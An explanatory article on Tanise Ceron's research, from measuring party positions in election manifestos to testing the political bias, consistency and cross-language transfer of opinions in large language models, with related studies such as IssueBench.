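# Tanise Ceron on political worldviews and bias in large language models

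## Ceron's career and her work on party manifestos

Tanise Ceron is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In her earlier studies, she developed ways to identify political parties' positions from their election programmes. In her later ones, she examines the political opinions that appear in the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both involve the problem of how to show that a party or a model "leans left", and whether it does so on every issue or only on some.

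Ceron comes from Turvo in Brazil and took her doctorate at the University of Stuttgart under the computational linguist Sebastian Padó. She defended her thesis, *Methods for Mining Political Opinions from Texts and Large Language Models* (2025), in October 2024. During the doctorate she worked in MARDY, a project in which computational linguists and political scientists tried to automate the analysis of political debate. The German Research Foundation funded it. *Automatic Analysis of Political Debates and Manifestos* (Ceron, Barić and colleagues, 2024) describes two lines of work in the project. One reconstructs from newspaper reports which politician demanded what. This gives rich detail, but every new topic needs its own list of demands and new hand labelling. The other line, to which Ceron's thesis belongs, compares whole parties through their election programmes, with less detail and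 little or no hand labelling.

Ceron is now a postdoctoral research fellow at Bocconi University, according to her profile page at MilaNLP, the university's language-processing group. Since January 2025, she and Amelie Wuehrl have also led the University of Stuttgart's *MULTIVIEW* project, which is building a news recommender that offers readers a wide range of perspectives. In a related study, *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025), Ceron and her colleagues tested whether 15 "frames" (the aspects of an issue that a report emphasises) drawn up for American news also fit Brazilian news. The frames broadly fit, though some rarely occurred and unfamiliar issues tended to fall into general fallback frames.

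Nearly all of Ceron's research is joint, and her thesis consists of four co-authored papers. She estimates that she did about 65% of the work on a 2022 paper on German parties, 60% on a 2023 paper that breaks the comparison down by issue, and 40% on a 2023 paper covering 41 countries, for which Dmitry Nikolaev trained and evaluated the models. She also estimates that she did 40% of the work on the 2024 paper testing political worldviews in language models.

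### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that learns from text to predict words. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A large language model learns this from a huge text collection, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then train it further, in post-training, to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. The manifesto studies used smaller, related models to turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than to generate text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so researchers can calculate how similar two sentences are.

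A manifesto is the programme a party publishes before an election. A voting advice application is a questionnaire that matches voters with parties by comparing their answers to the same policy statements. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is useful to researchers because it records each party's own answers on the same concrete proposals.

Ceron sorts political opinions into three levels. The lowest is a stance on a single policy, such as whether birth in a country should entitle a person to citizenship. The next is the policy issue, a group of related policies such as those on migration. An opinion at this level requires some consistency, since a person who favours open borders in one respect will generally favour them in others. The broadest level is ideology, which covers many issues and is usually measured on the left–right scale. This scale roughly contrasts a progressive, redistributive state with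 a conservative, market-oriented one.

She also separates two tasks that earlier research treated as one. *Scaling* places parties on an axis fixed in advance, such as left to right, while *positioning* measures how close parties are to each other on whatever topics their texts discuss. She criticises earlier studies for computing distances from entire manifestos and then checking the results against left–right scores. In a country where politics does not divide along left–right lines, a method could measure the distances between parties correctly and still fail that check. She counts a method as left–right scaling only if it first selects the passages relevant to left and right.

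A score on a fixed axis is easy to interpret, and it is comparable across countries and years if the axis means the same thing everywhere, which political scientists dispute. But producing the score requires labelled text, and the scheme doesn't cover a new topic such as COVID-19 until somebody adds it. Positioning works on any text, but it produces only a number, with no indication of what two parties agree or disagree about.

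The labelled text comes from the Manifesto Project, whose corpus holds 5,151 manifestos from more than 67 countries. Its coders give every statement in a manifesto one of 143 categories. Many of these include a stance, so that "Military: Positive" and "Military: Negative" are separate labels. From the counts, political scientists compute a left–right score known as RILE:

$$\text{RILE}=\frac{R-L}{R+L+O}$$

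Here $R$ is the number of statements in categories the project lists as right-wing (such as law and order, and free enterprise), $L$ is the number in left-wing categories (such as peace, and welfare expansion), and $O$ is the number of all other statements. The score runs from −1 to 1, so a manifesto of 1,000 statements with 200 on the right-wing list and 350 on the left-wing list scores −0.15. The score is standard but much criticised, mainly for being inflexible, and studies have found that coders often disagree unless they are well trained. These problems matter here because two of the three manifesto studies treat these labels as the correct answers.

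### How close are two parties?

Ceron, Blokker and Padó (2022), in *Optimizing text representations to capture (dis)similarity between political parties*, asked how much hand labelling a computer needs to recover the distances between parties. They used the 2021 manifestos of the six main German parties, which contain 17,052 sentences. As ground truth, they used the parties' answers to the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements of that year. They coded agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and neutrality as 0, then computed the distance between each pair of parties. The Greens and Die Linke were closest, at 0.18. The conservative CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD were each other's nearest neighbours on the right, but at a distance of 0.45.

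The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a model made for comparing sentences. The researchers trained it further on manifestos from 2013 and 2017, in triplets: an anchor sentence $S_a$, a sentence $S_p$ from the same party, and a sentence $S_n$ from a different party. Training minimises

$$\max(\lVert S_a-S_p\rVert-\lVert S_a-S_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0)$$

The penalty is zero when the same-party sentence is closer to the anchor than the other party's sentence by at least $\epsilon$. In another version, they grouped sentences by topic instead of party.

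Next they needed a way to get from sentences to parties. If labels for topics exist, one can compare what two parties write on the same topic. For the case without labels the researchers devised "twin matching". Every sentence in one manifesto gets paired with the most similar sentence in the other, its twin, which will usually be about the same thing. The similarity of the parties is the average over these pairs, divided by a term that corrects for how repetitive each manifesto is:

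$$\text{sim}(P_1,P_2)=\frac{\sum_{s\in P_1}\cos(s,\,\text{twin}(s,P_2))}{|P_1|\,\big(C(P_1)+C(P_2)\big)}$$

$C(P)$ is the highest similarity between any two different sentences within manifesto $P$.

Such embeddings tend to bunch together in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated sentences look alike. A last step, whitening, counters this by transforming the embeddings so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread out.

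The best result, a correlation of 0.70 with the Wahl-O-Mat distances, came from twin matching with the party-trained model, applied only to sentences that a classifier had identified as containing a political demand. Using all sentences gave 0.69, so the filtering made almost no difference. Neither set-up needed topic labels. Whitening was essential, since the same party-trained model reached only 0.13 and 0.16 without it.

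This is encouraging, but the 0.70 figure is less reliable than it looks. Six parties make only fifteen pairs, all from one election in one country, and the figure is the best of 48 combinations of model and method tried on those same fifteen distances. When the researchers grouped the parties by the computed distances, the best models put the Greens with the Social Democrats rather than with Die Linke. The study does show fairly clearly that topic labels are unnecessary at this level of detail.

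### Splitting the distance by issue

The overall distance between two parties can hide a large disagreement on a single issue. Suppose there are four issues, and distances run from 0 to 1. Parties A and B are 0.1 apart on each of the economy, the environment and education, but 0.7 apart on migration, so their average distance is 0.25. Parties A and C are 0.25 apart on every issue, so their average is also 0.25. B and C are equally close to A overall, but a voter who shares A's position on migration and cares mostly about that issue would see C as close and B as an opponent.

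Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Additive manifesto decomposition*, built a four-step procedure to recover this detail, again for the German manifestos of 2021.

1. They defined the issues. The 143 categories are too fine for the purpose and split supporters from opponents, so the researchers measured how similar the sentences in each pair of categories were and merged similar categories. After some additions by hand they had 13 policy issues. "Military: Positive", "Military: Negative" and "Peace", for instance, became "military and peace".
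2. They trained a classifier to assign sentences to the 13 issues, for use on new manifestos that nobody has labelled yet. It takes in each sentence together with the one before, because a line like "There is still a lot to do" has no topic of its own.
3. They computed the distance between each pair of parties within each issue, then averaged over issues. Every issue counts equally, however many pages a party devotes to it.
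4. They reduced the distances within each issue to a single line on which one can see the parties side by side.

The classifier labelled 64.5% of sentences correctly after training on German, Austrian and Swiss manifestos, and 62.5% after training on German ones alone. Always guessing the most common issue would have been right 14.5% of the time. With human labels, the best correlations were 0.94 with RILE and 0.84 with a second measure, the distance between parties in how often they mention each category. With the classifier's labels, they were 0.79 and 0.80. The two RILE figures come from different embedding models, so the difference between them overstates the effect of using predicted labels. The model that reached 0.79 with predicted labels had reached 0.87 with human ones.

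The RILE figures are the weaker evidence by the thesis's own argument, because the method measures distance on all issues, while RILE measures only left-right position. Both benchmarks rely on the Manifesto Project's labels, so unlike the Wahl-O-Mat answers, neither is an independent check.

The parties' arrangement varies by issue. On military matters and immigration, they line up almost exactly from left to right, with correlations above 0.85. On foreign relations and the EU, the AfD stands apart while the other parties cluster together, which the researchers attribute to its opposition to EU membership and its stance on Russia. On education and technology, the AfD and Die Linke, at opposite ends of the usual scale, come out close to each other; both call for more education and more investment in infrastructure. The researchers had no independent measure of party positions within these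 issues, so they judged the results by what they knew of German politics. The results look plausible, but a method based on similar wording could place two parties close together for reasons other than agreement.

When no human has labelled the manifestos, Ceron recommends using only the seven issues on which the classifier exceeded 70% accuracy. Its accuracy was 86.9% on military and peace but 27.9% on a mixed category around political authority. However, the paper's figures suggest that accuracy is only a rough guide to how well the resulting party distances match those from human labels. The 70% cut-off would exclude immigration, where the classifier was right 53.8% of the time but the distances correlated at 0.96 with the human-labelled ones. It would keep labour and welfare, where accuracy was 72.7% and the correlation was 0.69.

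### Forty-one countries

Both of these studies concern one election in one country. In *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning*, Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó (2023) moved from measuring distances between parties to placing them on a scale. They tried to predict the RILE scores of 1,314 manifestos from 41 countries in 27 languages, including Georgian and Armenian.

They compared two approaches. In *label aggregation*, a classifier labels every statement, much as human coders do, and the RILE formula turns the labels into a score. The classifier can choose among all 143 categories or only among left, right and other. In *direct prediction*, a model built for long inputs reads several pages at once and outputs a score without labelling single statements. They tested each approach in two situations that political scientists face: a country with no labelled manifestos, and a new election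 in countries already covered. The table gives the correlations with the true scores. The label aggregation results in the table come from a multilingual model, while the long-input models, BigBird and Longformer, worked on English translations.

| Approach | New country | New election |
|---|---|---|
| Label aggregation, 143 categories | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Label aggregation, left/right/other | 0.72 | 0.90 |
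| Direct prediction, BigBird | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Direct prediction, Longformer | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Label aggregation performs best in every comparison, but it has an unfair advantage because human coders have already separated its input into statements, while the long-input models get raw text.

The method works surprisingly well, given that the classifier picked the right one of 143 categories for only 46% of statements in a new country. RILE depends only on the balance of left and right, so most mistakes have little effect on it. For example, a left-wing statement given the wrong left-wing label still counts as left.

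However, the mistakes affected right-wing statements more. In new countries, 66% of left-wing statements received some left-wing label and 8% received a right-wing one. Only 46% of right-wing statements received a right-wing label and 20% received a left-wing one, so right-wing manifestos often appeared more centrist than they are. The researchers attribute this to left-wing categories taking up a similar share of manifestos in every country, while the right-wing share varies much more. The problem largely went away once the training data included earlier manifestos from the same country.

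Ceron raises another possible cause at the end of the thesis. Several studies report that large language models lean left, and a similar lean in the models used here might make them worse at recognising right-wing text. She leaves the question open. The models that did the scaling are of a different type from chatbots and learned from different data, and the manifestos used for training tilted slightly left. Settling the question would take at least a new experiment with a balanced training set.

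Manifestos also appear only once per election, which limits what researchers can learn from them about an ongoing debate. In *Toeing the Party Line*, Maurer, Ceron and colleagues (2024) applied the distance method to Twitter, using hashtags instead of party labels to train the embeddings. The distances between parties computed from politicians' tweets resembled those from manifestos, even with fewer tweets from shorter periods.

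### From parties to models

One method Ceron carried over to her research on language models was using parties' answers to voting advice applications as a yardstick. A researcher can give a model the same statements that parties and voters respond to, then count how often the model agrees with each party. Each statement can be assigned to a policy issue because it concerns a concrete proposal, such as a heavier tax on air traffic.

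The other was analysis by issue alongside a single left–right score. A model that agrees with left-wing parties more often than with right-wing ones might do so on every issue, or it might agree with them heavily on the environment and disagree with them on policing. Its average would look the same in both cases. Ceron had seen the AfD and Die Linke placed close together on education, so she had reason not to infer a model's view of any one issue from its overall score. But a manifesto is a fixed text, while a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. The manifesto studies had no method for handling this, so the 2024 test of political worldviews had to supply one.

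## Testing whether a model has a political worldview

By 2023 several research groups had given language models political questionnaires and found that most leaned left. Feng and colleagues (2023) used the Political Compass, a test with one axis from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian, and nearly all their models scored on the left. Motoki and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer as a supporter of a given political side, compared those answers with its ordinary ones, and also found a strong lean to the left.

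Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, doubted that these results showed as much as they seemed to. One problem was reliability. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time. It may also favour the first option or the more common word. Ceron notes in her thesis that each earlier study checked for only some of these effects, and that several reported averages without saying how much the answers varied. The other problem was consistency, since a model whose answers lean left on average may not take a left-wing stance on every issue.

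### Bias and worldview

These two problems correspond to two definitions. A model has a *political bias* if it reliably prefers one side on a particular policy. The thesis's example is a model that always favours maximum working hours with compulsory overtime pay. A model has a *political worldview* if its reliable preferences also fit together, either within a policy issue or across issues on one side of the left–right scale. If the same model also reliably favoured fair wages and pensions, it would have a worldview on labour.

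Researchers in language processing usually define bias as deviation from an ideal or expected output. Ceron argues that this definition cannot work for politics, because people disagree about the ideal output and choosing one would favour part of the population. She instead borrows the idea of representation bias from machine learning. This occurs when a system's data under-represents a group and the system then works less well for them. Any political preference represents the views of some citizens and neglects those of others, so it counts as a bias whichever side it favours. By this definition, a model that consistently backs moderate compromises is also biased.

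### The dataset and the reliability tests

To test models against both definitions, the researchers built ProbVAA, a dataset of 239 policy statements from voting advice applications for elections held between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. The parties' own answers show which positions are left-wing, so the questionnaire's designer does not have to decide, which is an advantage over the Political Compass. However, the statements are all European, and some concern matters that mean little elsewhere, such as the common currency.

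Each statement has five other versions. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases, and native speakers wrote a negation and a "semantic opposite", which reverses the meaning without using "not". For the German statement "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily", the negation would be "Air traffic is *not* to be taxed more heavily", and the opposite would be "Air traffic is to be taxed *less* heavily". The researchers tested the models only on English translations because the models had not learned to follow instructions in the original languages.

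They combined every version with six instructions. Some of these ask whether the model agrees or disagrees, while others ask it to classify the statement as, for example, "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. Each instruction also has a twin with the two options in reverse order. This makes 17,208 prompts per model, and the researchers collected 30 answers to each. A statement had to pass five tests:

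1. **Sampling.** The 30 answers to the same prompt clearly favour one side.
2. **Paraphrase.** The stance stays the same on the paraphrases.
3. **Negation.** The stance flips on the negated version.
4. **Semantic opposite.** The stance flips here as well.
5. **Option order.** The stance stays the same when the two options swap places.

For the sampling test, the researchers computed the share of answers in favour and its 95% confidence interval. A statement passes only if the interval contains neither 0.45 nor 0.55. If 24 of 30 answers agree, the share is 0.80 and the interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.94, so the statement passes. If 19 agree, the share is 0.63 and the interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.81, which contains 0.55, so the statement fails. The rule is slightly stricter than the usual one of excluding 0.5. If 21 agree, the interval starts at about 0.54, so the statement would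 pass the usual rule but fails this one.

The models had to take a side. The researchers left out replies such as "I don't have personal opinions", and from 14 candidate instructions they had chosen the six that produced the most usable answers. The study can therefore show which side a model takes when pressed, but not how often it would take one if it could decline or qualify its answer.

### Which models answered reliably

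The researchers tested six models, all current in 2023 and now long out of date. The table below gives their agreement scores (Cohen's kappa), where 1 means the same stance every time, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means the opposite stance every time. A perfectly reliable respondent would score 1 on paraphrases and −1 on negations and opposites. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements and their variants. The first three columns use those 50 statements, and the last column uses all 239.

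| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer to all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 35.9% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 74.8% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | – |

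The "70B" in a name like Llama-2-70B means the model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Larger models were generally more reliable, though Flan-T5 often did better than the slightly larger Llama-2-13B. Llama-2-70B nearly matched the students on paraphrases (0.89 against 0.90), but its score on negations was only about half theirs (−0.36 against −0.69). The two smallest models did no better than random answers on negations and opposites.

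Six students are too few for a precise human benchmark, and their own scores fell well short of −1. This need not be a mistake on the semantic opposites, since somebody who is happy with the current tax on air traffic can consistently reject both a higher and a lower one. Rejecting both a statement and its negation is inconsistent, so the models' low scores on negations are better evidence that they were not responding to the meaning of the statement.

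The large models passed all five tests on about half of the statements, and the small ones on about 10%. The study's findings about the politics of even the best models therefore rest on about half of the questionnaire. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, gave no reliable answers, so the study could not show at which stage of training the leanings arise. Ceron's later study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), also got only weak signals from base models.

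### What the reliable answers favoured

Ceron and colleagues next compared the models' reliable answers with the parties' answers. They sorted the parties into left, centre and right, mostly using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the models agreed with the questionnaire statements more often than they disagreed. Left and centre parties also tend to agree with these statements, while right-wing parties tend to disagree, so a model with no political preferences that agreed with everything would look left-wing. The researchers confirmed this by simulating one model that always agrees and another that always disagrees, and then analysed the real models' agreements and disagreements separately.

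The models were closest to left-leaning parties in both analyses. The disagreements are the more convincing evidence, because disagreeing should push a model towards the right. Even so, Llama-2-70B's disagreements matched left-leaning parties more often (10%) than centre parties (5.09%) or right-leaning parties (2.54%). The gap was smallest for Llama-2-7B. The researchers concluded that one can reliably claim a left lean only for the two largest models.

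For the analysis by issue, three annotators marked whether agreeing with a statement supports or opposes each of eight policy issues. Of the 239 statements, 193 fitted at least one issue. The score for an issue is

$$\text{Stance}=\frac{\#\text{agree}}{\#\text{annotated agree}}-\frac{\#\text{disagree}}{\#\text{annotated disagree}}$$

and runs from −1 (opposition) to 1 (support). The denominators are the numbers of statements for and against the issue. The paper's description of the numerators is ambiguous, but the score behaves as intended if they count how many statements of each type the model reliably accepts. Take an invented issue with ten statements for it and five against it. A model that reliably accepts seven of the ten and one of the five scores 7/10 − 1/5 = 0.5. One that accepted all fifteen would score 1 − 1 = 0.

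The next table gives the results for the four mid-sized and large models. The two small models had too few reliable answers on most issues.

| Issue | Statements for / against | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 29 / 9 | Strong support |
| Liberal society | 31 / 13 | Strong support |
| Expanded environmental protection | 24 / 8 | Clear support from Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, moderate from both Llama models |
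| Law and order | 14 / 5 | Support, except from Flan-T5 (too few reliable answers) |
| Liberal economic policy | 21 / 34 | Moderate support |
| Restrictive financial policy | 10 / 19 | Moderate support |
| Open foreign policy | 11 / 14 | Support from Flan-T5 only |
| Restrictive migration policy | 8 / 8 | No clear stance |

The result for law and order, normally a right-wing cause, was surprising, but it is also one of the weaker results. Only five statements go against the issue, so one answer changes the score by 0.2. The annotators also agreed less on law and order than on any other issue (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 for migration). In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which covers different models, nearly all the models had only a very weak stance on law and order.

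Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases but a consistent worldview on only a few issues, and they advised caution about calling a model left-wing. The caution seems right, but the two main pieces of evidence for inconsistency can be read differently. A voter can want generous welfare and tougher policing without contradiction, so this combination is inconsistent only by the left–right scale. The mixed answers on migration look like clearer evidence because they concern a single issue. But a moderate who favours some restrictions and rejects others would also score close to zero, and the formula does not distinguish such a person from somebody with no coherent view.

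### Newer models and real votes

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) replaced questionnaires with motions that parliaments had voted on, using 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They argued that a questionnaire of a few dozen statements depends on who selects them, while parliamentary motions cover everything a parliament deals with. They gave each model the part of each motion that proposes action, asked it to vote, and compared its votes with those of the parties. Most of the models were small, and one of the newest, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024.

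They found the same left-wing lean as the 2024 study. GPT-4o mini's answers matched the Dutch Socialist Party's votes on 77.1% of motions and those of the centre-right VVD on 41.1%. In Norway, its answers matched the far-left Red Party's votes on 72.0% of motions and those of the Conservatives on 23.6%.

Yes-saying may explain much of this, however. The paper's figures on how often votes changed imply that GPT-4o mini voted in favour of roughly nine motions in ten. Opposition parties use motions to put pressure on the government, and governing parties often vote them down, so a model that nearly always votes in favour will mostly match the opposition. The Norwegian results fit this pattern closely. Six of the nine parties held government office at some point between 2018 and 2024, and GPT-4o mini agreed with each of them, including the centre-left Labour Party (34.8%), on less than 40% of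 motions. It agreed with the other three, the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, on more than 60%. Comparing the models with one that always votes in favour, as the 2024 study did, would show how much of the lean remains.

Another experiment in the paper is less exposed to this problem. Chen and colleagues kept the text of a motion fixed and changed only the party that had supposedly proposed it. The models' support fell most consistently when the named party was right-wing conservative or far-right, and the effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini. When the voting instruction was reworded, the GPT models rarely changed their votes, while some of the small models often did. But Chen and colleagues did not negate or reverse the motions, the changes that the models of 2023 had handled worst.

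Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the questionnaire of Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. On 48 real Swiss referenda, most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referenda and Mistral Large on 83%, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that usually votes no agrees with them less. This tendency to vote no is the reverse of the yes-saying problem, and it makes both the leftward and the centrist results hard to interpret. Barmettler did not repeat the 2024 reliability tests.

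Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine newer models, including GPT-5, on 24 mostly international issues. A model's stance stayed the same under every prompting method in 118 of 216 cases. This result is not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because some of the methods added arguments for one side, so a model could change its answer in response to an argument rather than the wording. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 41 models took consistent ideological positions on 46 American policy questions. But their votes on bills and court cases, where the text rarely makes the political direction obvious, were scattered. Newer models may therefore have more of a worldview than those of 2023, at least when they can recognise which political side a position belongs to.

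### Is an erratic model less biased?

If any steady preference is a bias, then an erratic model is less biased than a steady one. By this logic, Llama-2-7B, which gave the same answer to all six instructions on barely a third of the statements, is less biased than Llama-2-70B. Ceron and colleagues recognise this problem but leave open whether reliable biases are acceptable if they match desirable values, or whether people would prefer models whose answers vary widely and show no consistent position.

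One advantage of erratic models is that they don't push millions of users in the same direction. But each user still gets a one-sided answer, and which side it takes depends on accidents of wording. Random answers can also misrepresent a population. If 80% of people support a policy, a model that supports it half of the time under-represents the majority. And a developer can warn users about a consistent lean, but can say little that is useful about an answer that depends on which option came first.

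Erratic answers may also not reflect political views at all. Alali and colleagues cite an argument by Lunardi and colleagues that a model whose answers change with the wording may not understand the concepts involved. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) offers a related hypothesis that the smallest models often score near the centre because their answers barely depend on the content of the question. The negation results also suggest that erratic answers aren't political, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has no opinion on it. Calling such a model "less biased" makes its lack of an opinion sound like a virtue.

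In her thesis, Ceron argues that no model can be politically neutral. A model that sometimes supports left-wing policies and sometimes right-wing ones may end up favouring the centre, which is also a worldview. Her ideal is an *impartial* model that reproduces the whole range of political opinion.

The 2024 tests could not identify a model that impartially reflects public opinion. Suppose that 60% of the public supports a policy and a model reflects this by agreeing in 18 of 30 answers. It would fail the sampling test, as would a model that had not understood the question. Other versions of the statement would distinguish the two, because the impartial model should still agree with paraphrases about 60% of the time but with the negation only about 40% of the time. A test for impartiality would have to keep these proportions, rather than reduce them to pass or fail, and compare them with opinion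 polls.

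## Political opinions across languages and in everyday use

The 2024 study of political worldviews questioned its models only in English and made them pick a side. A model might take different positions in German or Italian, or when a user asks for an essay instead of a yes or no. Ceron has since worked on both questions.

### One set of opinions or several?

Pew Research Center surveys show that people in some European countries place themselves well to the left of people in others. A multilingual model learns from text in many languages, so its answers in each language might reflect the politics of that language's speakers. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, set out two hypotheses. Either opinions transfer between languages and a model in effect has one set, or a model has separate opinions in each language.

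If a model answered the same questions differently in different languages, that would suggest it has separate opinions in each. Matching answers would not show that its opinions transfer between languages, because separate opinions can coincide by chance or as a by-product of training. The researchers therefore added a second step, in which they changed a model's opinions using English text alone. If its answers in the other languages also changed, opinions must transfer.

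In the first step, they tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used ProbVAA, the questionnaire dataset from the 2024 study, and collected 516,240 answers per model and language. Six models passed at least half of the reliability tests: Phi-3.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-23-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, Command R and GPT-3.5. The four bilingual models, each built for English and one other language, all failed. This is unfortunate because opinions specific to a language seem most likely to appear in these models.

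The six remaining models showed no significant overall difference between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Three of the six also varied significantly by language on the environment or the welfare state. The models differed from each other far more than the languages did. All but Llama-3.1-8B leaned left on average, and Mixtral leaned furthest. (Scores above zero are right-leaning in the study's figures, though one sentence in the paper has this wrong.)

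The lack of significant differences is weaker evidence for single issues than for the overall stance. Only 16 statements concern migration and 19 concern law and order, so the tests could easily miss a moderate difference on either issue.

### Changing a model's politics in English

In the second step, the researchers trained Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization. In this method, each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the original model so that the new model does not drift too far from it. The penalty for one example is

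$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to the original. Suppose the original model gives "disagree" a probability of 0.4 and "agree" 0.6, and "disagree" is the preferred answer. If training moves these to 0.8 and 0.2, the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, so the penalty falls.

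The examples came from the Manifesto Project corpus, using English-language manifestos from seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. The researchers drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and showed each with the answer options in both orders, giving 20,000 examples per dataset. For a statement in favour of regulating markets, the preferred answer is "agree" in the left-wing dataset and "disagree" in the right-wing one. Half of the preferred answers are disagreements, so a model cannot succeed by learning to always agree.

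The training moved both models in the intended direction on most issues, almost equally in all five languages. Afterwards, Phi-3.5 showed no significant difference between languages, while Llama-3.1 showed one, on the welfare state, after training to the right. Training to the right had a much larger effect than training to the left. The researchers attributed this to the models having started on the left. When they sorted the statements by the standard left–right score instead of by policy issue, the models moved less, perhaps because that score covers many topics that the questionnaire does not.

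This is good evidence that opinions transfer from English to the other four languages, at least in two small models, but it doesn't show how. English may work as a model's "first language" because it dominates the training data, or the languages may be so closely linked inside the model that training in any of them would shift opinions in the rest. Training a model on Italian manifestos and testing it in English would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include that test. The trained models also gave fewer usable answers, especially in French (86.5%, against 98.1% for the six original models), possibly because they replied in English more often.

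The results also don't cover Chinese, Arabic or languages with little text online. Weeber and colleagues think a model is unlikely to behave differently in a language with little text in its training data than it does in English. But they also cite Choenni and colleagues, who trained models on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian and found that differences in cultural values between languages persisted.

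Developers therefore cannot adjust a model's politics in one of these languages and assume that its politics in the others will stay the same. Whether a model's politics *should* vary by language is less clear. Somebody who writes in Spanish may live in Madrid or in Mexico City, so matching a model's answers to local opinion would require knowing the user's country, which language alone does not reliably indicate.

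### The objection to forced choices

All of these results depend on questions that few people would ask a chatbot. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made this objection in detail in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They reviewed 12 studies that gave language models the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements with four possible answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and no neutral option. Ten of the studies used prompts that pushed the model to choose one of the four answers.

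Röttger and colleagues first removed the pressure to take a side. Four of the ten models then gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant gave one only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 were refusals. GPT-3.5 generally answered when told that the user would otherwise lose their job, while GPT-4 hardly ever answered, whatever the threat. They argued that if a model takes a side only under such pressure, researchers have little reason to treat that side as the model's opinion.

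They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the written pieces. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format itself produces some of the agreement, the same tendency to say yes that the 2024 worldview study had to control for. The written answers were also generally further right on economics.

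Röttger and colleagues recommended tests that resemble actual use, thorough checks on wording, and claims limited to the setting tested. Ceron's reliability tests meet the second recommendation better than anything in the 12 studies. They do not address the first, since a model can give the same forced answer to every rewording and still write something different in an essay. Questionnaires can still be defended on practical grounds. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass because it allows consistent comparison on a large scale, and limits its conclusions to positions on that test.

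### IssueBench

A year later, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, the kind of test that the objection called for. The work came partly from Ceron's group at Bocconi, and the researchers thank her for feedback. They collected requests for help with political writing from real chatbot conversations, then replaced the topic of each with a blank and kept the rest, including the spelling mistakes. This gave 3,916 templates, from essays to "a very bad and chaotic rap". Combining them with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, produced 2.49 million prompts.

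They ran a subset of these on eight models from 2024 and had another model classify each text on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, with refusals as a separate class. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts from neutral prompts fell into the same class. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues, and GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was usually neutral on 69 of those, including the ethics of abortion, and usually took a side on the other 111. Some of the sides it took are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but it also consistently took more controversial ones, such as support for gender-inclusive language.

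Users could mostly override the default stances. For 197 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o mini usually complied when asked to write negatively, though it often included a point for the other side. Steering was harder when the model favoured the issue more strongly by default.

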